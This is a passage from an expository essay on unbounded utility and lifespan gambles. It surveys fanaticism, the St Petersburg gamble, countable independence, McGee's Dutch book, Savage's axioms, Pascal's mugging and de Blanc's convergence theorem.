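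Infinity obsession might not change ordinary behaviour much, because looking after one's health also improves the odds of living to see a discovery that makes infinite life possible. But the reasons would change, and the misery of lung cancer would become a minor consideration in deciding whether to smoke. In some situations, behaviour would change too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible, and who are right. They could build a finite utopia, but if they are infinity-obsessed they spend almost everything on research into infinite payoffs, and each failure makes them only slightly more pessimistic.

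A timid person may not be able to keep clear of all this. Suppose she is nearly certain that a bounded function gives the true value of a long life, but she has some small credence in the view that value is simply the number of years. Suppose also that she treats this uncertainty as she would any other, by maximising expected utility, and that she prefers whatever one view favours and the other doesn't oppose. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 then implies that her own utility function is a weighted sum,

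u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂,

with both weights positive. Since u₂ has no upper limit, neither does u. The weight α₂ could be 10^−1,000 and BB(1000) years would still overwhelm it. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, also holds that recklessness wins when people are unsure which view is right.

Beckstead and Thomas treat the result as a possible objection to this way of handling uncertainty. A person could instead, for example, act on the theory she finds most credible. That seems reasonable, since a procedure that lets any theory with an unbounded scale determine her choices, however little she believes it, doesn't protect her from bad theories.

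### Arguments for fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts fanaticism, which is nearly the same condition as recklessness and which most people consider absurd. He argues that intuitions about probabilities as small as one in a trillion deserve little trust, because people misjudge even much larger ones. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, some subjects treated a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss as zero and would pay nothing to insure against it.

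He concedes, however, that the devil's trades don't settle the matter, and his case depends on further arguments. Someone may find it easier to refuse a trade than to accept fanaticism, and he sees no obvious problem with refusing except that it is counterintuitive.

Scale independence is the principle that if lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, multiplying the value of every outcome by the same positive number shouldn't change the ranking. A bounded agent who values years violates the corresponding principle for lifespans. With τ = one million years, she prefers a 50% chance of 300 years to 100 years for certain, but she prefers 100 million years for certain to a 50% chance of 300 million. Wilkinson shows that a non-fanatic who respects scale independence has a worse problem. For her, there must be two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, such that the tiniest benefit at the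 higher probability is at least as good as any benefit, however large, at the lower one.

A bounded agent can give up the scale principle. Wilkinson defends the principle by arguing that he is multiplying moral value itself, and that another unit of value is by definition worth as much as the last. This argument seems much weaker for lifespans than for the total good in the world, because the risks a person would take for more years need not be proportional to the number of years.

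Wilkinson also allows for this difference when he discusses an objection by the philosopher Bradley Monton. A common argument for maximising expected value is that it does well over many repetitions, and Monton answers that people live only once. Wilkinson finds this quite persuasive for choices about one's own life. For moral decisions, he replies that very many people make them, so even improbable gambles succeed somewhere. This reply doesn't apply to the woman with the devil's ticket, because nobody else is gambling alongside her and she gets no further draws if the ticket fails.

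The most intricate argument involves uncertain events that the choice can't affect. Suppose a non-fanatic prefers some modest good for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of any amount of good, however large. Add to both options the unknown total value of life in the ancient Indus Valley. If her uncertainty about that value is spread widely enough, over roughly a billion times the modest good, the risky option is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given overall total, and more likely to reach some totals. Almost every decision theory then recommends the risky option, by a principle called stochastic dominance. But suppose she would still prefer the safe option after learning the exact value of life in the Indus Valley, whatever it was. She would then have to choose the risky option now, even though she could predict that she would choose the safe one after years of archaeology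 had revealed that value.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that fanatics have the same trouble. Suppose a fanatic is offered two independent gambles like the earlier one, each better than all its outcomes. If the second has slightly better payoffs, she must prefer it. Yet whatever it pays, she will wish she had the first gamble instead, because no finite payoff is as good as that gamble. She too can predict that she will change her mind. If it is irrational to rank two options one way when one would rank them the other way whatever one learned, fanaticism is false, so Wilkinson can't use that principle to support it.

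Russell also examines the complaint that timid theories are sensitive to distant events. This complaint rests on separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes their ranking. A short argument shows that a version of this principle has strong consequences. Assume that only the number of lives matters, and compare saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 101. Suppose also that a distant galaxy contains no extra lives when the gamble succeeds and between 1 and 100 when it fails, with each number equally likely.

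With the safe option, the total is 1 with probability 1%, and each number from 2 to 101 has probability 0.99%. With the gamble, each number from 1 to 100 has probability 0.99%, and the total is 101 with probability 1%. Compared with the safe option, the gamble shifts a little probability from the worst total to the best, so it is better. Removing the distant galaxy shouldn't matter, so a 1% chance of saving 101 lives is better than saving one for certain. The same method works for a chance of one in a trillion, which leads to fanaticism.

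But separability can't be true in general if numbers are all that matter. Let W be a lottery that creates 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Two more lotteries, X and Y, depend on W's outcome and an extra coin toss. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W; on tails, they swap. Taken separately, X and Y each have the same probabilities as W with one life subtracted from every outcome, so W is better than either. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create twice as many lives as W, and so do the two copies, so the two pairs are equally good if only numbers matter.

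A fanatic can keep separability for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, which is all the 1% argument needs. Russell asks what reason to believe this restricted principle wouldn't equally support the general one, and leaves the question open. Wilkinson later replied in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023) that the premises of such an argument can be justified despite these objections. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defends a narrower fanaticism that applies only to rescuing people, and suggests that we may often be right to hesitate over fanatical conclusions even if fanaticism is true.

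Russell describes every consistent view as strange and does not declare a winner, but the analysis helps the bounded side. Expected utility with a bounded function satisfies stochastic dominance and never requires a person to choose against what she knows she would conclude after learning more. However, it must either let distant facts affect her choices or deny that enough good in one place can always compensate for a loss in another. Fanaticism used to look like a tidy theory with alarming consequences. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, it still has those consequences but is much less tidy.

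### Refusing to rank, and refusing to calculate

A person who gives up transitivity can say what most people feel, that each ticket is better than the one before and that the last is worse than the first. The philosopher Larry Temkin has discussed this option most extensively. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined towards it, but they think it fair to become more confident in it after seeing the drawbacks of the alternatives.

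Like Yudkowsky's tempter, the devil can then sell her back what she started with. She could refuse to deal with him, but she still wouldn't know which ticket to take if he offered her all 50,001 at once, because she would prefer some other ticket to each one. Wilkinson adds that the strongest arguments against transitivity assume several different kinds of value are at stake. Here the tickets differ only in the number of happy years and the chance of getting them, which makes a cycle harder to justify.

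In 2024 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defended the more radical view that we may set formal decision theory aside when the values involved are huge. This has some appeal for lifespans of 10^50,000 years. The authority of the axioms comes from cases in which people know roughly what they are choosing between, and a person who applies them without that knowledge may only be extending a habit.

The trilemma remains even if she sets expected utility theory aside, because the proof doesn't rely on it. Any ranking she makes of the tickets, even by feel, will be reckless, timid or intransitive. She could decline to compare tickets beyond a certain size, but then she would no longer consider each trade an improvement. That counts as timidity, which requires only that the old ticket is not worse than the new one. She also has to decide where "huge" begins. Whether to accept ten years at 99.9%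 is an ordinary medical decision, and each later ticket differs from the one before it by the same two factors.

She gains permission to stop without a formula. She can take seven tickets, or fifty, and keep a 95% chance of an immensely long life, without claiming to know the utility of 10^51 years. A bounded function would give her a reason for stopping where she does, but only after she had chosen a value of τ, and she has little more to guide her in choosing τ than in choosing which ticket to stop at.

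## The St Petersburg gamble and endless series of bets

Someone who measures utility in years can accept every reckless trade and blame her discomfort on intuitions formed with much smaller numbers. A contradiction is harder to dismiss, and Beckstead and Thomas derived one from a gamble that has to be better than itself. Similar arguments, which don't require anyone to judge how good BB(10000) years would be, have persuaded many people that utility must be bounded even if every payoff is finite.

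### A gamble better than anything it can pay

In the St Petersburg gamble with years of life as the prize, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player lives for another 2^n years. She has a 1/2 chance of 2 years, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Her chance of getting 64 years or less is 63/64, and she is practically certain to get a finite number.

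Each possible payoff adds exactly one year to her average lifespan, since 2^−n times 2^n is 1, and there are infinitely many payoffs, so the average is infinite. The difficulty remains even if we don't call the average infinite. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) compares the gamble with a shortened version that gives nothing if the first n tosses are all tails. The shortened version gives exactly n years on average. The full gamble gives the same number of years whenever the shortened one gives any, and it also gives years in the remaining cases, so it must be better. An agent who counts years therefore prefers the full gamble to n years for certain, whatever n is. She prefers it to each of its own payoffs, and she would give up a guaranteed BB(10000) years to play.

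The gamble isn't worth as much as an endless life either. It is sure to pay a finite number of years, so someone who already had an endless life would not trade it for the gamble. No outcome, finite or infinite, is exactly as good as the gamble. Russell and Isaacs conclude that no number, even an infinite one, can be its utility, because any candidate would be either too low or too high.

An agent with a bounded utility function values the gamble the same as some finite, certain payoff. If U(t) = t/(t + 100), with t in years, the gamble's expected utility is about 0.062, the same as the utility of 6.6 years for certain.

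Diminishing returns don't avoid the problem unless they make utility bounded. If U has no upper limit, then for every n some lifespan has a utility of at least 2^n. A gamble can award that lifespan when the first heads comes on toss n. Cut off after n tosses, the gamble has an expected utility of at least n, so the full gamble is better than any given lifespan. For the agent whose utility is log₁₀(t + 1), payoffs of 99 years, 9,999 years, 99,999,999 years and so on produce this result, because their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on.

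The construction works even for the agent whose utility for BB(n) years is n. She was cautious enough to turn down a 5% chance of BB(10000) years to keep BB(1000). But a gamble might offer her a half chance of BB(2) years, a quarter chance of BB(4), an eighth chance of BB(8), and so on. She would give up a guaranteed BB(10000) years for this gamble, although it gives her only a 1 in 8,192 chance of living at least that long.

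### Countable independence

Russell and Isaacs show that a fanatic who treats a gamble as better than everything it pays can lose money, because when she chooses between two such gambles she can predict that she will change her mind. Lin, for example, values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble in dollars. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate gamble of the same kind and to add $100, so she spends $50 on a ride to the stranger's house. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. She keeps her own unplayed ticket, as she would have after any other result, and is $50 poorer.

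Russell and Isaacs trace her trouble to a principle they call countable independence, which extends the ordinary independence axiom from mixtures of finitely many lotteries to mixtures of infinite lists of them. Take lotteries X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, …, and probabilities that add up to 1. If every Y is at least as good as the X with the same number, then mixing the Ys with those probabilities gives a lottery at least as good as mixing the Xs. If, in addition, some Y with a positive probability is strictly better than its X, the mixture of the Ys is strictly better.

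Suppose that a gamble G is better than each of its outcomes. Replacing every outcome with a copy of G, with the probabilities unchanged, gives G again. But each copy is better than the outcome it replaces, so countable independence implies that G is better than itself.

The case for countable independence is nearly the same as the case for ordinary independence. People who violate the ordinary axiom can end up following one plan when another was sure to turn out better. They sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, and they may reject the advice of a friend who shares their goals and knows more. Lin has these problems too. Before she sets out, she would rather commit to the swap than find out what the other ticket has paid. The question of what it paid has infinitely many possible answers, but that makes no obvious difference, since many ordinary questions do too.

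Some philosophers deny that rationality places any demands on a series of choices made at different times. On this view, Lin has done nothing wrong, because each of her decisions was reasonable when she made it. Russell and Isaacs answer that this view would also undermine the usual defence of ordinary independence. An expected utility maximiser who accepts it gives up one of her best reasons for maximising expected utility.

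### Contradictions without a utility function

In 2022 the computer scientist Paul Christiano published a proof on LessWrong that concerns preferences alone and doesn't assume that a utility function exists. Let L₀ be immediate death, and let L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on be a list of lifespans. He considers three properties:

- **Unbounded utilities:** L₀ is worse than a half chance of L₁, L₁ is worse than a half chance of L₂, and so on without end, with death as the alternative each time. For someone who counts years, lifespans of 1, 3, 9 and 27 years would begin such a list.
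- **Dominance:** if every lottery in one list is worse than its counterpart in another, then mixing the first list gives a worse lottery than mixing the second with the same probabilities.
- **Antisymmetry:** no lottery is both better and worse than another.

No preferences can have all three. Let G be the lottery that gives L₀ with probability ½, L₁ with probability ¼, L₂ with probability ⅛, and so on. We can write it in two ways:

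G = ½·L₀ + ¼·L₁ + ⅛·L₂ + …

G = ½·(½L₀ + ½L₁) + ¼·(½L₀ + ½L₂) + ⅛·(½L₀ + ½L₃) + …

The second line describes the same lottery. Each bracket gives death a probability of ½, so death still has a total probability of ½, while L₁ still has ¼, L₂ has ⅛, and so on. But each term in the first line is worse than the matching bracket in the second: L₀ is worse than the first bracket, L₁ than the second, L₂ than the third, and so on. Dominance then implies that G is worse than itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

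The proof doesn't use completeness or transitivity, and it doesn't require each lifespan to be twice as good as the last. Christiano notes that an improvement of 0.00001% at every step leads to the same result, so the argument also applies to someone who would always accept a tiny cut in her chance in exchange for a long enough life.

A common reply is that the paradox arises only because a series doesn't converge. One can "prove" that 1 equals 2 by regrouping such a series, but nobody concludes that arithmetic is flawed. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Trust in Bayes*, compares such paradoxes to false proofs in algebra, which usually hide a division by zero. He suggests that the counterpart in decision theory is an infinity that nobody has constructed as the limit of finite cases.

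This is a fair complaint about a proof that adds up utilities, but Christiano's proof regroups only probabilities. Probabilities are never negative and add up to 1, so their order and grouping make no difference. Someone who blames the divergence must still give up one of the three properties, and the usual choice is dominance. If she refuses to rank any two gambles with infinite expected utility, she can't say that such a gamble gets better when every payoff grows by a year, or when all the good outcomes become twice as likely. And if she gives any positive probability to playing a St Petersburg gamble later, whatever she does now, then all her present options have infinite expected utility and she can't rank them either.

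Christiano's stronger results add outcomes that are bad without limit. Suppose that a year of suffering cancels a happy year, and that death counts as zero. A gamble gives one happy year with probability ½, 3 years of suffering with probability ¼, 9 happy years with probability ⅛, 27 years of suffering with probability 1/16, and so on. The first four payoffs contribute +0.5, −0.75, +1.125 and about −1.69 years to the average. Every group is worse than death if we pair the payoffs from the start, but better than death if we leave the first payoff on its own and pair the rest.

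A much weaker dominance principle is now enough for a contradiction. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries is worse than an outcome if every lottery in it is worse than that outcome, and better if every lottery in it is better. This principle implies that the gamble is both worse and better than death.

In the last version, each payoff matters exactly twice as much as the one before, so the contributions alternate between +½ and −½. Christiano replaces dominance with the principle that if every lottery in a mixture is exactly as good as a given outcome, so is the mixture. He also assumes transitivity and that a coin flip between two lotteries falls between them in value. One way of pairing the payoffs makes the gamble exactly as good as death, while the other leaves a half chance of a happy year unpaired.

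Someone who bounds the value of happiness but not the badness of suffering avoids the stronger results. The weak result still applies to her, because the same proof works with ever longer periods of suffering in place of L₁, L₂ and L₃.

Christiano thinks unbounded utilities are the easiest thing to give up, but he admits that a person may not be free to do so, because whether her utilities are bounded depends on what she wants. If she can't give them up, he suggests that she stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, which is a far more drastic change than adopting a bound.

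### How much of a bound these arguments require

Russell and Isaacs reach their conclusion without relying on the usual case for bounded utility, which they consider weak. Like Wilkinson, they distrust the intuition that it is absurd to give up a lot for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. In one experiment they mention, people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than others would pay to save 2,000. They also reject the argument that a bound is realistic, because they think a theory of rationality should cover possible people with unlimited wants, even if actual people's wants are limited.

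The decision theorist James Joyce argued that an unbounded utility function gives some gambles infinite utility, and that infinite utilities conflict with dominance. Russell and Isaacs reply that the conflict arises only if there is a single infinite value. If there were only one, a certain endless life and a 50% chance of one would be equally good. Distinguishing between infinite values avoids this.

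Limitedness, a condition derived from countable independence, rules out any endless list of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some fixed baseline. With death as the baseline, for example, Y is at least twice as good as X if a half chance of Y, and otherwise death, is at least as good as X for certain. Every bounded utility function satisfies this condition.

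Some preferences that no single utility function can represent also satisfy countable independence. Russell and Isaacs give the example of Maggie, who can go to an aquarium, go to a park or stay at home. She prefers any increase in her chance of the aquarium, however small, to any increase in her chance of the park, which makes her an agent of Hausner's kind. Russell and Isaacs show that complete and transitive preferences satisfy countable independence exactly when a list of bounded utility functions, ranked by priority, can represent them.

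Someone with such preferences could treat BB(10000) years of life as infinitely better than BB(1000), so that she would accept any positive chance of the longer life in place of the shorter. But she could not treat every term in the endless series BB(10), BB(100), BB(1000) and so on as infinitely better than the one before, because that would again produce a gamble better than each of its possible outcomes.

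### McGee's endless series of bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each seem favourable to an agent but together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Vann McGee constructed one against agents with unbounded utility in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). Someone offers the agent the bets below on a fair coin that is tossed until it lands tails. The amounts are in units of utility, which are years for an agent who counts years.

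| Bet | Loss | Gain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 9 if on toss 2 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 21 if on toss 3 | +0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | 45 if on toss 4 | +0.0625 |

Each loss is twice the previous loss plus 2, and each gain is twice the previous gain plus 3. Every bet has a positive expected value. The first loses only if tails never comes, which has probability zero, and each later bet's loss is twice as likely as its gain but less than half as large. But if she takes them all and tails first comes on toss 3, she wins 21 on the third bet, loses 22 on the fourth, and neither wins nor loses on the others. Whenever tails first comes, she loses one more on the next bet than she has just won, so she is sure to lose 1 overall.

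An agent with only 50 years to live can still take the sixth bet, which could lose her 94 years. She loses them only if tails first comes up on toss 5, and in that case the fifth bet has already won her 93. If she takes the bets in order, her total never falls more than one year below the original 50.

If she takes only the first ten bets, she has a 511 in 512 chance of losing a year and a 1 in 1,024 chance of gaining 3,069 years, for an average gain of nearly 2 years. Every finite part of the series is therefore a reckless gamble of the familiar kind, and she is guaranteed to lose only if she takes the whole series.

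With a bounded utility function, the series ends. If the best possible life is worth at most 1,000 units more than what the agent has, nobody can offer her the ninth bet, because it would have to pay 1,533. More generally, if her total utility stays within fixed limits, the expected value of all the bets together is the limit of the expected values of the first N bets as N grows, so favourable bets can't add up to a guaranteed loss. Neel Krishnaswami made essentially this point in reply to *Trust in Bayes*, arguing that a bound is what allows an agent to choose one bet at a time by expected value and still do well overall.

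The simplest objection is that no one ever faces infinitely many bets. This answers McGee's series in practice, but not the St Petersburg gamble, which is a single bet. One could also insist that no decision has infinitely many possible outcomes. If one finite list of outcomes covers every decision, some outcome on it has the highest utility, so the utility function is bounded. For the case where there is no such list, Christiano asks how parents should think about decisions that affect what their child will do later, since the child may face any of infinitely many decisions and the parents have to consider them all at once.

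Yudkowsky objects to the step from finite to infinite series. For every N, the first N bets are worth taking, and their average value rises towards 2 (or 0.5 in his version, which begins one toss later), but the whole series is worth −1. Since the payoff of the infinite series isn't the limit of the finite payoffs, he sees no reason why the right choice should be the limit of the right choices in the finite cases.

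Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, develop a similar reply with a story about Eve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can take any number of them, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever else she takes, she is better off with any given piece than without it, yet she should not take them all. If she chooses all her pieces at once, she should take some large finite number, although a larger one would always be better. In the same way, someone who judges each of McGee's bets favourable isn't committed to accepting all of them, and can accept a million and stop.

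This reply has a drawback when Eve decides about one piece at a time, can't commit herself in advance, and is sure that taking one piece won't influence her later choices. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality then requires her to take every piece and lose the Garden. They regard this as a misfortune that can happen to a rational person who can't commit herself in advance.

Bounded agents can suffer such misfortunes too, because all the pieces together make up only one apple. In Yudkowsky's example, someone can exchange half a dollar today for 75 cents tomorrow, then for 87.5 cents the next day, and so on. If she always waits, she never gets anything, even if no amount of money could be worth more to her than a dollar. In both cases, going on forever is much worse than stopping at any finite point, whether or not utility is bounded. McGee's series therefore seems weaker evidence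 for a bound than the St Petersburg gamble, which causes trouble without an endless series of decisions.

McGee himself was reluctant to conclude that utility must be bounded. In a passage that Russell and Isaacs quote, he objects that a bound would require a person to give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today, if those years began far enough in the future. Like the complaint about refusing to pay a penny for a longer life, this objection assumes that the small pleasure is worth the same however good the future will be.

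Arntzenius and colleagues offer an example without that assumption. Methuselah says that for any positive probability, there is some number of extra years he would rather have at that probability than a dollar for certain. His preferences seem perfectly coherent to them, but they require an unbounded utility function. Russell and Isaacs also find Methuselah's preferences reasonable. Yet someone with these preferences would stake any finite lifespan on a suitably constructed gamble, and Russell and Isaacs don't claim to know which consideration is stronger.

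### Savage's axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published seven axioms from which one can derive both an agent's probabilities and her utilities. The axioms apply to acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Savage and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later discovered that the axioms imply that utility is bounded, which Savage had not foreseen.

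Fishburn's proof, published in 1970, starts from a St Petersburg act. Suppose utility has no upper limit. The axioms guarantee separate events with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so an act f can give a lifespan with a utility of at least 2^n on the nth event. This act is better than every lifespan. Let g be the same act, except that it gives a better lifespan on the first event, for example 50 years instead of 2. Then g is also better than every lifespan.

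By Savage's seventh axiom, an act is at least as good as another if it is better than every outcome the other could have. So f is at least as good as g. But g is better than f on an event with probability ½ and identical to it everywhere else, so by the other axioms g is strictly better. This contradiction shows that utility has an upper bound, and a mirror-image proof shows that it has a lower bound.

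This would be a strong argument for a bound if all seven axioms were equally convincing. Wakker attributes the bound to the requirement that an agent rank all acts, including those with infinite expected utility, for which he knows of no sensible complete ranking. He relaxes only this requirement, so that the agent has to rank only acts with finite expected utility, and shows that the rest of Savage's theory is then compatible with an unbounded utility function. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) had earlier given axioms of this kind for lotteries. They allow an unbounded utility function and some lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, but keep every expected utility finite.

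*Utility need not be bounded*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes another change to the axioms. It would keep St Petersburg gambles as "second-class citizens", much as mathematicians accept functions whose integrals are infinite, but exclude from the start any game in which enormous gains and losses alternate. Given Savage's theorem, a person therefore has to choose between bounding her utility and leaving some acts unranked or out of consideration.

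### Making enormous payoffs improbable enough

Both Fishburn's axioms and Wakker's suggest a general defence of unbounded utility, which is that it does no harm if very large payoffs are improbable enough. Suppose that a person values inhabited planets in proportion to their number, without limit, and thinks that there are n of them with probability 2^−n. The expected number is

½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + … = 2.

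The possibilities above a hundred planets contribute only about 8 × 10^−29 of a planet in total. Whether the average is finite depends on both her utilities and her probabilities. If her utility were n² instead of n, the average would be 6. If her utility doubled with each extra planet, every term would equal 1 and the sum would be infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble.

A person can maintain this arrangement consistently. A mixture of two lotteries with finite expected utility also has finite expected utility. If a good has finite expected utility given her beliefs, it still does after she learns anything to which she had given a positive probability. The proofs by Christiano and by Russell and Isaacs don't apply to her because they rely on mixtures that she would leave out.

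An agent with unbounded utility can keep her expected utilities finite only if she is certain that nobody will ever offer her a St Petersburg gamble. Even a credence of one in a googol is too high, because a googolth of an infinite expected utility is still infinite. She can give some credence to every finite limit on the number of tosses someone can pay for, as long as her credence falls fast enough as the limit rises. After watching a coin-tosser pay out correctly a thousand times, she must still be sure that his resources have a limit. If her utility is the number of years she lives, her probability of living BB(n) years, where BB is the busy beaver function, must also fall below 1/BB(n) for all large n, which doesn't happen under an algorithmic prior.

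Christiano doubts that reasonable beliefs meet these conditions. Physics doesn't rule out several ways in which there could be vastly more people than we expect, and he gives some of them probabilities of 1% to 20%. He also objects that improbability doesn't settle what a person prefers. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she still has reason to doubt the judgments behind those preferences even after learning that B can never happen. The defender can reply that she shouldn't rely on her judgments about gambles she will never face, but then she shouldn't rely on her judgment that ever longer lives are better without limit either.

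An agent with an unbounded utility function is reckless even when all her expected utilities converge. If she values every additional year equally and is sure that no St Petersburg gamble exists, she avoids the contradictions that divergent expectations cause. But she will still trade a guaranteed BB(1000) years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of BB(10000) years, where BB is the busy beaver function.

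### Where the bound can be

A bounded utility function avoids these contradictions no matter how high its bound is. Suppose an agent counts each year up to BB(10^6) and gives no value to any beyond that. Her preferences satisfy countable independence and all of Savage's axioms, and she never prefers a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes. McGee's series of bets against her must end, though only after roughly log₂ BB(10^6) bets. But BB(1000) and BB(10000) are both below her limit, so she too accepts the one-in-a-trillion chance.

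The agent who gives no value to years beyond the first 1,000, and so won't accept any added risk for the longer life, satisfies the same principles. So does the agent with the index function, who needs a 55% chance of the longer life. A person who accepts the case for a bound therefore still has to decide how much of her utility comes from years beyond BB(1000).

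## The mugger who offers Busy Beaver payoffs

The lifespan offers so far came with stated chances, such as 50% or one in a trillion. When a stranger promises BB(1000) years of life, nobody states the chance, so the listener has to decide how far to believe him. She will probably believe him less the more he promises, but on a standard way of assigning probabilities, his promise can grow much faster than her belief shrinks. This problem is known as Pascal's mugging.

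### Two muggings

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The listener is almost certain that he is lying. But even if her probability that he is telling the truth is a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives practically 3↑↑↑↑3 expected deaths. An agent who minimises expected deaths would therefore pay.

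*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) replaces the threat with an offer of happy days. The victim is the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who values every happy day equally and without limit. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to take the wallet now and bring back more money later. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would return with ten times what the wallet holds. He thinks 2,000 times is much less likely, since he doubts that the man has that much money. The mugger then claims that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will do so at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days for it. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

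In a sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. Russell asks how far this would protect Pascal from later muggers.

Accepting offers like the mugger's can do much more harm than the loss of a wallet. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a case in which Satan offers Pascal a toss of a biased coin every fifty years. Heads brings a million times Graham's number of happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth. The chance of getting heads even once in 20 million tosses is one in Graham's number. Pascal accepts every time, and humanity suffers for a billion years. The usual appeal to many repetitions doesn't support him, because refusing is the policy most likely to turn out best.

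One common reply to the mugger is that paying him is as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, so the possibilities cancel. But people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that the cancellation would have to be exact. If the two probabilities differed by one part in a googolplex, the difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still determine whether to pay.

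Another reply is that paying once will attract other liars who promise enormous payoffs. That is a good reason to refuse a mugger in real life. But for someone with an unbounded utility function, the money she would lose to later muggers is also negligible compared with a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

### Why the promise outruns the doubt

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. An algorithmic prior gives a hypothesis a weight of about 2^−n, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that states it. This is a precise version of Occam's razor. Twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely, but the penalty depends only on the program's length, not on how long it runs or how large a number it produces.

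If the mugger promised to save a googol lives, a sceptic could answer that a complete description of him is complicated, because it must cover the physics of his universe, his mind and his reasons for making the offer. If the description takes more than 332 bits, the hypothesis has a weight below 1 in 10^100, and the expected number of lives saved is below one. To reject a promise of a googolplex lives in the same way, she would need a description more than a googol bits long, yet changing "googol" to "googolplex" adds only a few bits. For this reason, *Pascal's Muggle* argues that Bostrom's version is too mild. Its payoff is only 10^18 days, and Yudkowsky would readily give a random stranger's claim a probability below 1 in 10^18.

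The Busy Beaver function measures how fast the payoff can grow. One hypothesis is that the mugger will give her one year of life for every step that some n-bit program takes before it halts. Stating this hypothesis takes n bits for the program plus a fixed number c for the rest of the story, so its weight is about 2^−(n+c). The longest-running n-bit program that halts takes BB_L(n) steps, where BB_L is the Busy Beaver function for program length. Since BB_L outgrows every computable function, the payoff multiplied by the weight has no upper limit.

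The known values of BB(n) give a rough picture, although n here counts states, not bits. Specifying one of the 16.7 trillion five-state machines takes about 44 bits, so a weight of 2^−5 is far too high. The last column below instead uses as its weight the chance of drawing the winning machine at random from all n-state machines.

| n | BB(n) | 2^−n times BB(n) | BB(n) divided by the number of n-state machines |
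|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 21 | 2.6 | 0.000004 |
| 4 | 107 | 6.7 | 0.00000002 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | about 1.47 million | 0.000003 |

With the stricter weight, the product falls until n = 4 and rises at n = 5. At n = 6 there are about 6 × 10^16 machines, but BB(6) is so large that dividing it by this number makes no visible difference.

A machine with 1,000 states takes about 24,000 bits to describe. If the rest of the mugger's story takes another 10,000 bits, a promise of BB(1000) years has a weight of about 1 in 10^10,200. For the agent who counts years, that chance is still worth more years than anyone could write out in digits, so she would give up both her wallet and the rest of her natural life for it.

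Her probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability of N years has to fall faster than 1/N on average as N grows, but not at every N. An algorithmic prior assigns almost no probability to nearly all enormous numbers, because they have no short description. It can therefore assign much larger probabilities to the few that do, such as 3↑↑↑3, and a mugger can choose one of those.

### De Blanc's theorem

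The mathematician Peter de Blanc turned this argument into a theorem. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2007), the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent feeds in a number, which stands for an action, and receives another, which stands for the result. It has already tried finitely many inputs and now considers a new one, k. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

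- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- A program can calculate, from the text of any such hypothesis, a positive number that is no larger than the hypothesis's probability.
- The utility of a result, ignoring its sign, is always at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

Under these assumptions, the sum that should give the expected utility of k never settles on a value.

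The proof lists all programs in order and defines B(j) as the largest result that any program up to number j produces for input k. Like the Busy Beaver function, B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. Otherwise some computable function F would exceed B everywhere. But some program looks up its own number p in the list and outputs F(p), so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption that F exceeds B everywhere.

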